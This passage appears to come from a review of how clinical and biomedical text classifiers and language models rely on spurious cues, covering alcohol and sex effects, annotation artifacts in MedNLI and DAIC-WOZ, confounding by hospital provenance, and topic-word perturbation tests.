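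|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 19% | 47% | 56% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 8% | 20% | 44% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | 23% | 66% | 61% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on SHAC | 2% | 32% | 20% | 41% |
| Med42 70B, three examples | 6% | 36% | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen 72B, three examples | 46% | 49% | 71% | 57% |

The Llama models produced more false positives on notes that documented drinking or smoking, and the most on notes that documented both. Med42, a Llama model with extra medical training, did no better than ordinary Llama on notes that documented both. Qwen produced false positives almost everywhere, and smoking made no overall difference to its rate.

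The fine-tuned model is the closest of the six to an ordinary trained classifier, although it is generative and Sakib and colleagues tested no encoders. Fine-tuning reduced errors in every group, but 71 of the 74 remaining false positives were in notes that documented drinking or smoking. A hospital that looked only at the average would see a large improvement and miss this concentration.

These rates alone do not show that the words caused the errors. Sakib and colleagues grouped the notes by what the patient did, so a note containing "denies alcohol" counts as alcohol-negative even though the word appears in it. Drinkers' notes may also describe drug histories that are harder to interpret.

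The researchers therefore deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the models again. In notes that documented drinking, the large Llama model's false-positive rate when prompted without examples fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The rates for the other four set-ups they tested this way fell by 5.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Deleting mentions of smoking from smokers' notes lowered the rates less, by about 2 to 5 points.

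Mentions of alcohol cause some of the errors, but deleting them from every note left most of the gap between drinkers and other patients. The large Llama model still flagged 55.2% of drinkers' notes and 25.2% of the others. Smoking may explain part of the remaining gap, since 86 of the 145 drinkers also smoked, but it cannot explain all of it. Among the 59 notes that documented drinking but no smoking, the deletion reduced the false alarms from 33 to 24, which is still 41% of those notes, compared with 16% of notes that documented neither. The deletion may have left behind phrases that hinted at drinking, such as "two a week", or the model may have been reacting to other signs of hardship.

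The model may also be misunderstanding the category. Alcohol and nicotine are drugs in the pharmacological sense, so a model that has to extract every mention of a drug may include them without inferring drug use from drinking. Worked examples and fine-tuning should correct that misunderstanding, and both lowered the error rates. So did prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or warned against assumptions, though none of these removed the gap.

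The source of the association also depends on the model. Sakib and colleagues suspect that the prompted models learned it in pretraining, since they had not trained on SHAC's labels. The fine-tuned model could also have learned it from SHAC, if drinkers in the training notes were more often drug users.

The large Llama model also made more errors about men than about women. Without examples, it flagged drug use in 71.2% of male drinkers and 53.7% of female drinkers who had no documented drug use. Among patients with no documented drinking, the rates were almost equal, at 28.4% for men and 29.1% for women. The fine-tuned model had a similar gap among drinkers, with 36.5% for men and 22.0% for women. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models use the patient's sex as a signal.

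That goes further than the comparison allows, because the men's and women's notes differ in more than sex. For instance, doctors may have recorded heavier drinking in the men. There were also only 41 female drinkers, so the first gap is barely larger than chance could produce. Qwen had the opposite gap, flagging 68.3% of the women and 60.6% of the men. A better test would change the patient's sex and keep the rest of the text the same.

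### Changing only the patient's sex

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, ran a similar test on a different task, using hospital discharge summaries from the i2b2 2008 Obesity Challenge. Experts had judged whether each patient had any of 16 conditions. The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 a summary, a sentence stating the patient's sex and a question about one condition, with "Yes", "No" and "Questionable" as the possible answers. They asked each question twice, once for each sex, and counted how often the answer changed.

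| Condition | Summaries | Answer changed | Condition | Summaries | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 531 | 53.5% | High triglycerides | 587 | 24.4% |
| Heart failure | 243 | 37.9% | Peripheral vascular disease | 557 | 24.2% |
| Diabetes | 572 | 35.1% | Acid reflux disease | 488 | 23.8% |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 552 | 35.1% | Sleep apnoea | 597 | 21.3% |
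| Venous insufficiency | 526 | 30.2% | Asthma | 572 | 14.0% |
| Depression | 582 | 29.6% | Osteoarthritis | 566 | 12.0% |
| High cholesterol | 503 | 27.6% | Gallstones | 593 | 11.3% |
| Obesity | 554 | 24.7% | Gout | 598 | 9.7% |

Overall, about a quarter of the answers changed. On a second dataset, with 13 criteria for joining clinical trials, 37.2% did.

The paper's abstract describes this as swapping a word in the clinical notes, but the swapped word was in the prompt and the summary stayed the same. One of the two prompts could therefore contradict the record, for example by following a summary about a 72-year-old woman with a statement that the patient was male. The word also appeared prominently, just before the question. The results may not hold when a patient's sex is recorded as doctors normally record it, in an opening phrase and scattered pronouns.

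Sakib and colleagues hold that every change in prediction is an error, because the clinical evidence alone determines the right answer. When a model answers "Yes" for one sex and "No" for the other, one answer must be wrong. Whether a patient has documented diabetes, for example, does not depend on the patient's sex.

A change to "Questionable" is harder to judge, because a careful reader who saw that the prompt and the record disagreed about the patient's sex might suspect a mix-up and not give a firm answer. The published rates count these changes together with reversals from "Yes" to "No".

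Sex differences in how common these conditions are is unlikely to explain the results. The prompt also told the model to consider implicit clinical indicators as well as explicit mentions, so the patient's sex might be weak evidence when a summary leaves the diagnosis open, since some of the conditions are more common in one sex. But gout, which is much more common in men, had the lowest rate of change, and hypertension, which is common in both sexes, had the highest.

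Even if every change involved an error, the model might be wrong only when the prompt gives the wrong sex, and a hospital would rarely use such a prompt. The 25% therefore measures instability and does not estimate how often the model would be wrong in practice.

The instability seems closely related to the model's mistakes. The paper's method for correcting answers fixed 17.7% of all errors, including 19.8% of those that occurred with only one of the two sexes and 4.9% of the rest. About 86% of the errors must therefore have occurred with only one sex, so most of the model's wrong answers would have been right if the prompt had given the other sex.

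This could mean that the model relies heavily on the patient's sex, or that its choice between answers is often so close that almost any small edit can change it. The experiment did not include a neutral edit, such as adding that the patient is an adult, which would help to separate the two explanations. Swapping the sex still changed 21.2% of the answers when the researchers reworded the whole prompt, so the effect is not limited to one wording. However, this does not show how many answers would have changed after a neutral edit.

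In the drug-status test, deleting the mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of the same small model's predictions. This measure differs from the drop in false positives in the earlier experiment, which counts only the net change in errors and can stay small even when many individual predictions change.

### Words that rise and fall with a model's score

Some researchers look for influential words without editing any text. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, trained BERT models to find reports whose conclusion contradicts the findings. (PET/CT scans combine images of metabolic activity with X-ray images.) Starting from 30,633 cancer reports from hospitals in Oxford, they created errors by swapping "left" and "right", changing a word for the body site or the severity of disease, or replacing the whole conclusion.

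For each site and severity word, they then calculated a "keyword lift":

lift(w) = mean P(inconsistent | w present) − mean P(inconsistent | w absent)

P(inconsistent) is the model's estimated probability that a report contains an error. On average, it was higher for reports with "proximal", "lower" or "thoracic" and lower for those with the opposite terms, "distal", "upper" and "abdominal". "Moderately" had a positive lift and "moderate" a negative one. There is no obvious medical reason for an adverb and its adjective to have opposite lifts, so the model may have learned arbitrary associations with words.

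But a flawless detector could produce such a pattern too. Suppose that 300 conclusions contain "upper" and 100 contain "lower", and that the findings use the same word as the conclusion. The test set includes every report as written and again with the word in the conclusion swapped. "Lower" now appears in 500 reports, of which 400 (80%) contain an error. "Upper" appears in 700 reports, of which 400 (57%) contain an error. A flawless detector would give reports with "lower" a higher average probability of containing an error because that word was rarer in the original reports.

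Warr and colleagues built their test set in much this way and acknowledge that the lift does not establish causal importance. A direct test would be to change "upper" to "lower" in both the findings and the conclusion, so that they still agree, and check whether the model's output changes.

Two other tests in the paper are more informative. The first was a simple rule that flagged a report when its findings and conclusion disagreed on the swapped terms. The rule caught 45% of the errors and the largest BERT model caught 97%, so the model was doing more than matching those keywords.

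In the second test, Warr and colleagues retrained the model without any of the artificial errors that swapped "mild" and "severe". It then caught 71.5% of these errors in the test set, down from 97.4%. The model had evidently learned something about the particular words, but it could still detect most of the swaps without training on them. Some of the drop probably came from having fewer training examples, since swaps involving "mild" made up about 40% of the severity errors in training. Detection of other severity errors also fell, from about 96% to 81%. Leaving out the rarer swap between "faint" and "intense" lowered detection of those errors by only 8.8 percentage points.

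### One keyword, two specialties

A word can also be good evidence in one department and misleading in another. The obstetric classifier that Landi and colleagues built to detect stigmatising language did poorly on MIMIC-IV, a collection of notes from other specialties at a Boston hospital. Their annotators had found that several keywords could be stigmatising in one set and neutral in the other. "Difficult" was neutral when it described the delivery of a baby, but stigmatising in a Boston note that called a patient with alcohol problems a "difficult historian". "Argumentative" was stigmatising in an obstetric note about a patient who refused a caesarean, but neutral in a Boston note that reported what a man's wife had said about him.

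Some of the classifier's errors fit differences in how words were used in the two sets of notes. Every obstetric snippet with "angry" was stigmatising, so that word alone was enough to classify them correctly, but some uses in the Boston notes were neutral. "Believes" was always neutral in the obstetric notes but sometimes stigmatising in the Boston notes. The classifier often misclassified the uses that were new in the Boston notes, as one would expect if it had learned a fixed value for each word.

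Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to explain only part of the classifier's errors. It correctly labelled the Boston snippets for 7 of the 13 keywords that never appeared in the obstetric notes. Its mistakes on the other six often involved psychiatric notes, where the surrounding language was also new. The mix of labels also differed, with stigmatising snippets more common than privileging ones in Boston but less common in the obstetric notes.

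The error analysis suggests that the model relies on single words but does not prove it, because it uses only five Boston snippets per keyword and no edited versions of them. Even if the model does rely on "angry", the word is not a spurious cue, because it often bears on the label. The mistake would be not taking into account who is angry and who says so.

### Deleting the sentences that mention metastasis

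A model can also keep performing well without the words that seem most revealing. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, a month in advance, when doctors in Stockholm would first record that a patient's cancer had spread. Their main model combined a BERT-type encoder for Swedish clinical notes with data on diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions.

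Such a model might succeed just by finding notes in which a doctor already suspects metastasis, much as a model that predicts death might rely on the phrase "palliative care". To check this, the researchers deleted from the test notes, after training, every sentence that contained "metastas" or a tumour-stage code such as T2, N1 or M0. The table compares the AUROC with and without those sentences, first on a single test set and then in cross-validation, where each patient is in the test set once.

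| Cancer | Patients | Test set, full notes | Test set, sentences deleted | Cross-validation, full notes | Cross-validation, sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 743 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.852 |
| Colon | 387 | 0.820 | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.735 |
| Lung | 870 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.819 |
| Prostate | 1,890 | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.864 | 0.838 |

Only the colon cancer model's performance fell much on the single test set. That set contained fewer than 80 colon cancer patients, about 22 of them with metastasis, so a few cases could change the result substantially. The drop was much smaller in cross-validation, and Rugolon and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any of the four cancers. A model that depended mainly on explicit mentions of metastasis should have lost far more performance.

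The unchanged results for breast and lung cancer are weaker evidence than they look. The scores match to three decimal places, which suggests that the deletion removed little or nothing, and the researchers say those test sets may have contained no such sentences. The cross-validation results are more useful but imprecise. With the sentences deleted, the 95% confidence interval for colon cancer runs from 0.58 to 0.84.

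The deletion also didn't remove every clue of this kind. The search pattern matches a space followed by T, N or M and a digit, so it misses "pT3", the usual way to write a stage that a pathologist has confirmed. It also misses sentences that say a cancer has "spread". The researchers tested the deletion only on models that combined notes with other data, so laboratory results or prescriptions could have made up for the deleted text.

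Rugolon and colleagues also ranked the inputs by importance with SHAP and masked them one after another, starting with either the most or the least important. The order made little difference for the breast cancer model, which suggests that no small group of inputs dominated its predictions. The lung cancer model seemed to depend more on a limited set. Four models with the same design, trained at the same hospital, can thus differ in how much they depend on a few inputs.

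### Features that respond to more than a diagnosis name

Other contrary evidence comes from the models' internal representations. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) examined how 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families represent disease. They fed the models discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, grouped by main diagnosis into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

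For each chapter, they selected the ten features that best distinguished its summaries from the rest, and counted how many activated on other kinds of text. The figures below are averages over the chapters for the five Qwen models.

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full discharge summary from the chapter | 10, by construction |
| Name of a diagnosis alone | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Title of the chapter | 1.3 to 2.9 |
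| Full summary from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport or food | 0.016 at most |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation rather than its vocabulary. If only the diagnosis name mattered, "acute myocardial infarction" alone should have activated most of the ten circulatory features, but it did not.

The comparison between full summaries and bare names favours the full summaries, because the researchers chose features that worked on them and a long text gives each feature many more chances to become active. Length is not the whole explanation, because equally long summaries from neighbouring chapters activated hardly any of the features. But a summary about heart disease contains dozens of words that a summary about lung disease mostly lacks, such as the names of heart drugs and tests. Ten features that each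 respond to a different word would produce the same result. Shuffling the words of a summary, or deleting only the diagnosis names, would better separate the effect of narrative from that of vocabulary. Two or more active features out of ten is also a substantial response to a text of only a few words.

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so the researchers also tested whether the models use these representations. They combined the features for the correct chapter into a single direction and added it to the model's internal state while the model chose a chapter from a list. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models and by 2 points or less in the Gemma models. The representations therefore somewhat influence the answer, at least in the Qwen models, but the experiment does not identify which words in a summary produce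 them.

Another of their experiments is closer to the test with the patient's sex. Before asking for the chapter, they told the model it was a specialist in some field of medicine. Naming the right specialty raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points. Naming a wrong one had little effect on average, with accuracy staying within 0.3 points of the result without a role for the Qwen models and within about 2 points for the instruction-tuned Gemma models.

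The task may have made that phrase easy to ignore, because the summaries included the section that states the discharge diagnosis. The list of answers also gave several chapters the code numbers of a different chapter, such as respiratory codes for circulatory disease, which could have affected accuracy under every role. These results are average accuracies, whereas Sakib and colleagues counted changed answers. Counting how many answers changed under the wrong specialty would show whether these models were steadier than the small Llama model.

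## Cues left in clinical datasets by annotators, interviewers and hospitals

Some links between words and labels may reflect real patterns among patients, such as smoking and drug use going together. Others exist only because of how people built the dataset. The doctors who write its sentences, the interviewers who question its participants and the hospitals that supply its notes can all create such links unintentionally.

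### Doctors who write sentences to order

MedNLI is a set of clinical sentence pairs on which ClinicalBERT outscored BERT. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, built it using the method of SNLI, a dataset in which many of the labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone. They took the premises from the "past medical history" sections of MIMIC-III notes. For each premise, a clinician wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Four clinicians covered 4,683 premises in six weeks, producing 14,049 pairs.

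The hypotheses in MedNLI also contain clues to their labels. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained fastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly, against 33.3% for guessing. Romanov and Shivade had reported a similar score of 61.9%, which lies between the figures for SNLI and MNLI. Medical training evidently did not stop the writers from leaving clues. One of Romanov and Shivade's own systems, which compared the premise and hypothesis on 35 hand-made features, labelled only 51.9% correctly, fewer than a classifier trained without the premises.

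Herlihy and Rudinger looked for the words most typical of each label, then tested three habits that the clinicians seemed to have. The last column shows how many of the pairs that fit each habit have the expected label.

| Label | Typical words and phrases | Suspected habit | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "possible", "high risk", "responsive", "comorbidities" | Replace a specific term in the premise with a more general one | 45.2% |
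| Neutral | "smoking", "obesity", "joint pain", "acute stroke" | Suggest a plausible cause, such as drug use | 57.8% |
| Contradiction | "normal heart rhythm", "normal creatinine", "no treatment" | Mention the same thing as the premise, but negate it or call it normal | 83.8% |

A chi-squared test compared these shares with an even split across the labels, and all three differences were far too large to be due to chance (χ² = 59, 111 and 875, from top to bottom). But an even split is an odd baseline for the last habit, because a hypothesis that denies a fever reported in the premise does contradict the premise. The fastText result is better evidence of a flaw, because whether "normal creatinine" is a contradiction depends on the premise.

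The instructions may have encouraged these habits. For the premise "Patient has type II diabetes", the clinicians saw three sample answers. One used a more general term (the patient has a chronic condition), one named another common illness (the patient has hypertension), and one claimed that something was normal (the patient's insulin levels are normal without medication).

Most of these clues are spread over many words. In Herlihy and Rudinger's figures, none of the 15 most typical terms for any label occurs in more than 0.42% of that label's hypotheses. These figures understate how close contradiction comes to having a single-word cue, because the count treated each medical phrase as one term. "Normal vision" and "normal creatinine" counted separately, and eight of the 15 terms for contradiction begin with "normal". FastText processed the words individually, so it could learn "normal"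 as one frequent cue. It recognised 73% of the contradictions but only 54% of the entailments. Hypothesis length, which was a clue in SNLI, hardly differs between the labels here.

### Filtering out the easy pairs

Herlihy and Rudinger then used the AFLite algorithm to separate the pairs with obvious clues from the rest. In each round, AFLite trains 64 simple classifiers on different random parts of the data and has each one label pairs it did not train on. It finds the pairs that the classifiers label correctly more than 75% of the time and moves the 500 easiest to an "easy" set. The rounds continue until fewer than 500 pairs qualify or fewer than 5,620 remain, and the remaining pairs form the "difficult" set.

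The hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 0.40 on the difficult test pairs, compared with 0.63 on the full test set. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.37 on the difficult pairs.

The method itself causes some of that fall. AFLite labels a pair easy when simple classifiers get it right, so another simple classifier is bound to do worse on the rest. The published scores also imply that only about a tenth of the test pairs were difficult, which is too few to distinguish 0.40 from 0.37. Filtering this severe may discard sound examples along with the flawed ones.

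Adding the premise lowered fastText's score on the full test set from 0.63 to 0.51. FastText averages all the words, so it has no good way to compare two sentences, and the premise probably just diluted the clues in the hypothesis.

This evidence does not show how a transformer classifies MedNLI examples. BERT and ClinicalBERT scored well above fastText's hypothesis-only result, so they either used the premises or found subtler clues in the hypotheses. Even where fastText was also right, their correct answers could have come from relating the premise to the hypothesis, as Elazar and colleagues' results on SQuAD 2.0 suggest.

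### Interview questions that reveal the answer

In MedNLI, the clues come from annotators who knew the label when they wrote the hypotheses. An interviewer can also leave clues unknowingly by reacting to what a participant says.

DAIC-WOZ is a collection of interviews widely used to train models to detect depression. The depression scores come from a questionnaire. The interviewer, Ellie, is an animated character controlled by a person in another room, who chooses from 191 fixed prompts. In the training interviews, Ellie uses only 232 different words, while the participants use 5,858.

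Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one Longformer, a BERT-type model for long texts, on the participants' answers and another on only the prompts from the interviewer, Ellie. On 35 evaluation interviews, the model trained on answers reached an F1 of 0.72, averaged over the depressed and control groups, and the model trained on prompts reached 0.84. These scores correspond to nine and five misclassified interviews, respectively.

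Ellie's prompts are informative because they depend on the previous answer. A participant who reports a diagnosis of depression hears follow-up questions such as "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now", while other participants move on to a different topic. Most of these questions come late in the interview. When Burdisso and colleagues trained the model on only the second half of Ellie's prompts, it still scored 0.84, but it scored 0.60 when trained on the first half. Training on the participants' answers gave similar scores for the two halves, 0.67 and 0.73.

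To find the particular questions, the researchers used a different kind of model, a graph network, which assigns each word a probability of indicating depression. It scored 0.88 on Ellie's prompts and 0.85 on the participants' answers. In Ellie's prompts, the words that indicated depression were concentrated in a short stretch about past mental health problems. In one interview the model relied on just four questions, and "have you been diagnosed with depression" was not one of them. That makes sense if Ellie asks many people that question, whatever they answer.

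Past treatment for depression is evidence about a person's current state, and a follow-up question about therapy indirectly records that treatment. But this record depends on Ellie's script and would disappear if another interviewer asked everyone the same questions. A model that relies on it has not learned how depressed people speak. Burdisso and colleagues suspect that the prompts explain some of the high scores in earlier studies, which gave their models both sides of the conversation. They did not test those models, and a model with access to both sides might use either.

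### Do the interviewer's words help in other datasets?

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added two datasets. E-DAIC has the same format as DAIC-WOZ but a fully automatic interviewer. ANDROIDS contains Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 who were not depressed. The table gives the F1 scores of the Longformer models.

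| Interviews | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set (35) | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set (47) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC, development set (56) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, test set (56) | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The Italian result is striking, but the others are much less consistent than they appeared in the 2024 paper. On the same 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews, the interviewer-only Longformer now scored 0.73 instead of 0.84, which put it ahead of the participant-only model by about one interview. On the test set it did clearly worse. The researchers had picked each model's best configuration on the development set, which can easily inflate the score when there are so few interviews.

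Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model of meaning, like Longformer, may partly resist the shortcut. That does not fit the set-up well, because the interviewer-only model had only the prompts to learn from. More likely, what it learned from 107 training interviews did not generalize to other interviews. The graph network was more consistent, scoring 0.03 or 0.04 higher with the interviewer's words on ANDROIDS, both DAIC-WOZ sets and the E-DAIC development set.

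The transcripts are another reason for caution. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, the researchers extracted the interviewer's speech from the gaps between the participant's turns and transcribed it automatically. In one E-DAIC transcript, the interviewer says "Thanks for watching!", which looks like a transcription error. If the software invents words during silences, the text attributed to the interviewer may reflect how long the participant paused, which would be evidence about the participant.

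These cues are a few short phrases. In the two English datasets, the graph network relied mainly on "How do you cope with that?", "Do you still go to therapy?" and "Do you feel therapy is useful?". In the Italian dataset, it focused on questions about family, work and the past week. This is close to sparse reliance, but the evidence comes from the graph network's word scores, not from a transformer. A more direct test would be to delete the therapy questions from a transcript and rerun Longformer.

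### Notes that reveal their hospital

Hospitals often pool their notes because no single one has enough labelled examples. Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, describes a risk of pooling called confounding by provenance. The hospital a note comes from affects both its wording, for example through local headings, and how likely the note is to be positive. A classifier can then identify the hospital from the wording and predict the label from the hospital.

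Ding gives an example with two hospitals whose positive rates swap between training and use. Suppose also that every note from Hospital B has a heading that Hospital A never uses.

| Hospital | Training notes | Positive | Later notes | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the heading | 200 | 20 (10%) | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| B, with the heading | 600 | 300 (50%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |

The heading contains no information about any patient, yet in the training notes its odds ratio with the positive label is 9. A classifier that used only the heading would have an AUROC of 0.66 on those notes. On the later notes the odds ratio is 1/9 and the AUROC is 0.29, so the classifier would do worse than guessing. Testing on notes held out from the original pool would not reveal the problem, but scoring each hospital separately would. Either all of a hospital's notes have the heading or none do, so the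 AUROC within each hospital is 0.5.

Many words in real notes could mark a note as the heading does. *Finding relevant free-text radiology reports at scale with IBM Watson Content Analytics* compares British and American reports and mentions the spellings "tumour" and "tumor" and the American reports' frequent use of "assess" to introduce the reason for a scan. In MIMIC-III, the placeholders that replace names and dates could mark a note just as clearly, and one of the training remedies suppresses such markers.

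A single word can be enough to identify a hospital, but abbreviations, punctuation and the order of topics may identify it too. Deleting the British spelling "tumour" from a report would therefore leave most of these clues in place.

### Drug use at two hospitals

The Social History Annotation Corpus, in which Sakib and colleagues found that models falsely predicted drug use for drinkers and smokers, combines notes from MIMIC-III and the University of Washington. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, 2023) reports that 41.1% of the Washington notes are labelled with drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of the MIMIC-III notes. A word that appeared in every Washington note and no MIMIC-III note would therefore have an odds ratio of 2.8 with drug abuse, even if it were only part of a template.

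To test whether a classifier relies on where a note came from, Ding keeps the same two sources and changes only the mix, by sampling more positive notes from one source and fewer from the other. The ratio

α = p(positive | Hospital B) / p(positive | Hospital A)

describes the mix. In the two-hospital example, α is 5 in training and 0.2 afterwards. Ding then tests the classifier at many values of α and fits the line

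AUPRC = a + β · log₁₀(α)

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. A slope β near zero means the mix hardly affects AUPRC. In an example Ding plots, the classifier trained with α at 0.2 has a slope of −0.149, so its AUPRC falls by about 0.21 when the ratio is reversed to 5.

Unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a drop like that, because the classifier has seen notes from both hospitals. This design is therefore more informative than the obstetric classifier's poor results in Boston, where the words and the labels were both new. However, random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive notes, so the score can change just because that share has changed. Ding's first version of the test holds the share constant, but a later version, which allows more extreme mixes, does not.

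### Backdoor adjustment

If the hospital is known for every training note, a classifier can correct for it. An ordinary classifier in effect estimates

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

where x is the text, y the label and z the hospital, and the sum runs over the hospitals. The last factor is where the trouble comes in, because it is the probability that the wording gives to each hospital. Backdoor adjustment, a method from the theory of causation, replaces it with each hospital's overall share of the training notes:

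p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z)

In the example, suppose a note contains no evidence about the patient. The ordinary classifier gives it a 50% chance of being positive if it has Hospital B's heading and 10% if it does not. The adjusted classifier uses a weighted average over both hospitals, 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50%, so it gives the note a 40% chance with or without the heading.

The heading and the hospital always occur together, so the training notes cannot show which of them accounts for the label. One solution for a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, is to code the hospital as 10 instead of 1. The hospital then needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Because training penalises large weights, the classifier attributes most of the effect to the hospital rather than the heading.

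The adjustment can also make predictions worse. As long as the hospitals keep their original rates, a note's source helps to predict its label, and the adjusted classifier no longer uses that information. In the example, the AUROC of the heading alone would rise from 0.29 to 0.5 on the later notes but fall from 0.66 to 0.5 on notes like those in training. Similarly, in the tests on the drug-abuse notes, the adjusted classifier handled changes in the mix better overall but did slightly worse than the ordinary one for shifts in one direction.

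Those tests used logistic regression, with either single words or sentence vectors from a pretrained transformer as input, so they do not show how strongly a fully fine-tuned BERT would depend on the hospital. The method also works only for recorded confounders, and poverty is not recorded for most patients.

Related evidence for fine-tuned transformers involves the speaker's gender, rather than the hospital, as a possible confounder. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, trained models to detect dementia from transcripts of patients' speech and found that the models tended to overfit to the make-up of the training data. Disabling the weights associated with gender made the classifier less dependent on gender but slightly worse at detecting dementia.

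### Models trained at a single hospital

Some models perform almost as well at hospitals they were not trained on. In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, a BERT-type model trained on surgical notes from a main campus did not do significantly worse at satellite hospitals in the same system, even though the mix of labels there was considerably different, with many more bypass operations and far fewer valve repairs. Operation notes normally name the operation, which gives the model strong direct evidence.

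*Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports that a generative model with 24 billion parameters, fine-tuned on notes from a sleep centre in Bern, had an F1 of 0.92 there and a slightly lower 0.88 on American discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. One suspected reason for the drop is that doctors in Bern often list a stroke patient's other illnesses together in a section on risk factors, and the model may have learned to rely on this layout.

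Neither result is evidence against confounding by provenance, because each model was trained on notes from one place. There, a local heading or spelling is equally common in positive and negative notes, so it cannot become a cue for the label. It can become one when hospitals with different rates of positive notes pool their data, and pooling is the usual advice for making a model more general.

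## Topic words and method words in biomedical literature

A classifier trained on pooled hospital notes can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the illness. Similarly, a classifier trained to label research articles by type of study can learn to recognise the topic instead. Randomised trials, cohort studies and case reports appear in every field of medicine, but not equally often in each. If most of the trials in a training set compare drugs, a classifier may treat a drug's name as a sign of a trial. Topic words, such as "bupivacaine" (a local anaesthetic), describe what the researchers studied, while method words, such as "randomized", describe how they studied it.

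The difference matters to people who write systematic reviews because they need every study of a given design on their question, including studies of new drugs and rare diseases that no training set covers well.

### Changing the topic but not the study design

Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested a classifier by rewriting articles to change the topic but not the study design. They fine-tuned SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, to choose among 61 publication types and study designs, several of which can apply to one article. The dataset contains 166,192 articles, 33,205 of them for testing. The encoder receives each article's title and abstract, plus short sentences listing details such as the journal, keywords and chemicals.

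A program searched the test articles for terms in six categories: drugs and other chemicals, anatomy, disorders, genes, places and physiology. It could then make three kinds of change:

- Synonym substitution keeps the meaning, so "colorectal cancer" becomes "large intestine cancer".
- Concept substitution changes the subject, so "colorectal cancer" becomes "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV".
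- Random edits, made on top of a substitution, delete, insert or swap words.

A case-control study of bowel cancer would still be a case-control study if it were about bladder cancer, so the correct labels stay the same. In the most severe test, the program replaced every term it had found with a term for a different concept and then added random edits. The table shows how the classifier performed before Ming and colleagues tried any remedy.

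| Measure | Original articles | After the severest change |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Recall | 0.658 | 0.513 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.668 | 0.573 |

Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all 61 labels before calculating F1, so common labels count for more. It fell by 0.095, and the classifier lost 25.41% of its correct predictions.

Based on the published rates, for every 100 labels that the test articles should have had, the classifier correctly assigned about 66 before the change and 51 after it. It lost 17 of the original 66 and gained 2 that it had previously missed. The number of wrong labels it assigned fell from about 31 to 28.

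The classifier therefore mostly stopped assigning labels rather than assigning wrong ones. If it had learned to associate certain drug names with trials, putting those names into other articles should have produced new false positives. Any such effect was too small to outweigh the overall drop in labels. Perhaps many of the replacement terms were too obscure to be linked to any study design.

### Topic words or damaged text

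The drop of 0.095 is an upper estimate of how much the classifier relies on topic words, because the random edits also damage the text. Ming and colleagues intend the study design to remain recognisable, but acknowledge that the edits can make sentences hard to read. In their example, the edits shorten the name of the new disease to "Malignant neoplasm of dome urinary IV". Unless the procedure protects method words, it will sometimes delete "randomized" or separate "case" from "control". Even a classifier that ignored topic words entirely would then lose some correct predictions.

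The milder tests have no random edits, so they help to separate the two effects. Synonym substitution changes the wording but keeps the topic and study design, so any loss comes from the wording. Concept substitution also changes the topic. Both lowered micro-F1, and replacing more terms lowered it further, but replacing 30% of the terms with synonyms had only a limited effect. Concept substitution lowered it more than synonym substitution did, so the classifier seems to rely on the topic to some extent.

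Even this comparison is flawed, because "large intestine cancer" reads naturally in an abstract and the long name for a bladder tumour does not. Longer names can also push the end of an abstract past an encoder's length limit. A fairer test would swap one familiar disease for another, such as bowel cancer for breast cancer. A test set with only random edits would also have measured their effect directly.

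None of these tests isolates a single word. Even the mildest test replaces 30% of the topic terms, so a drop in performance could come from dozens of weak associations. The results are evidence that the models rely on topic vocabulary, which is a broader and probably more common problem than reliance on one cue.

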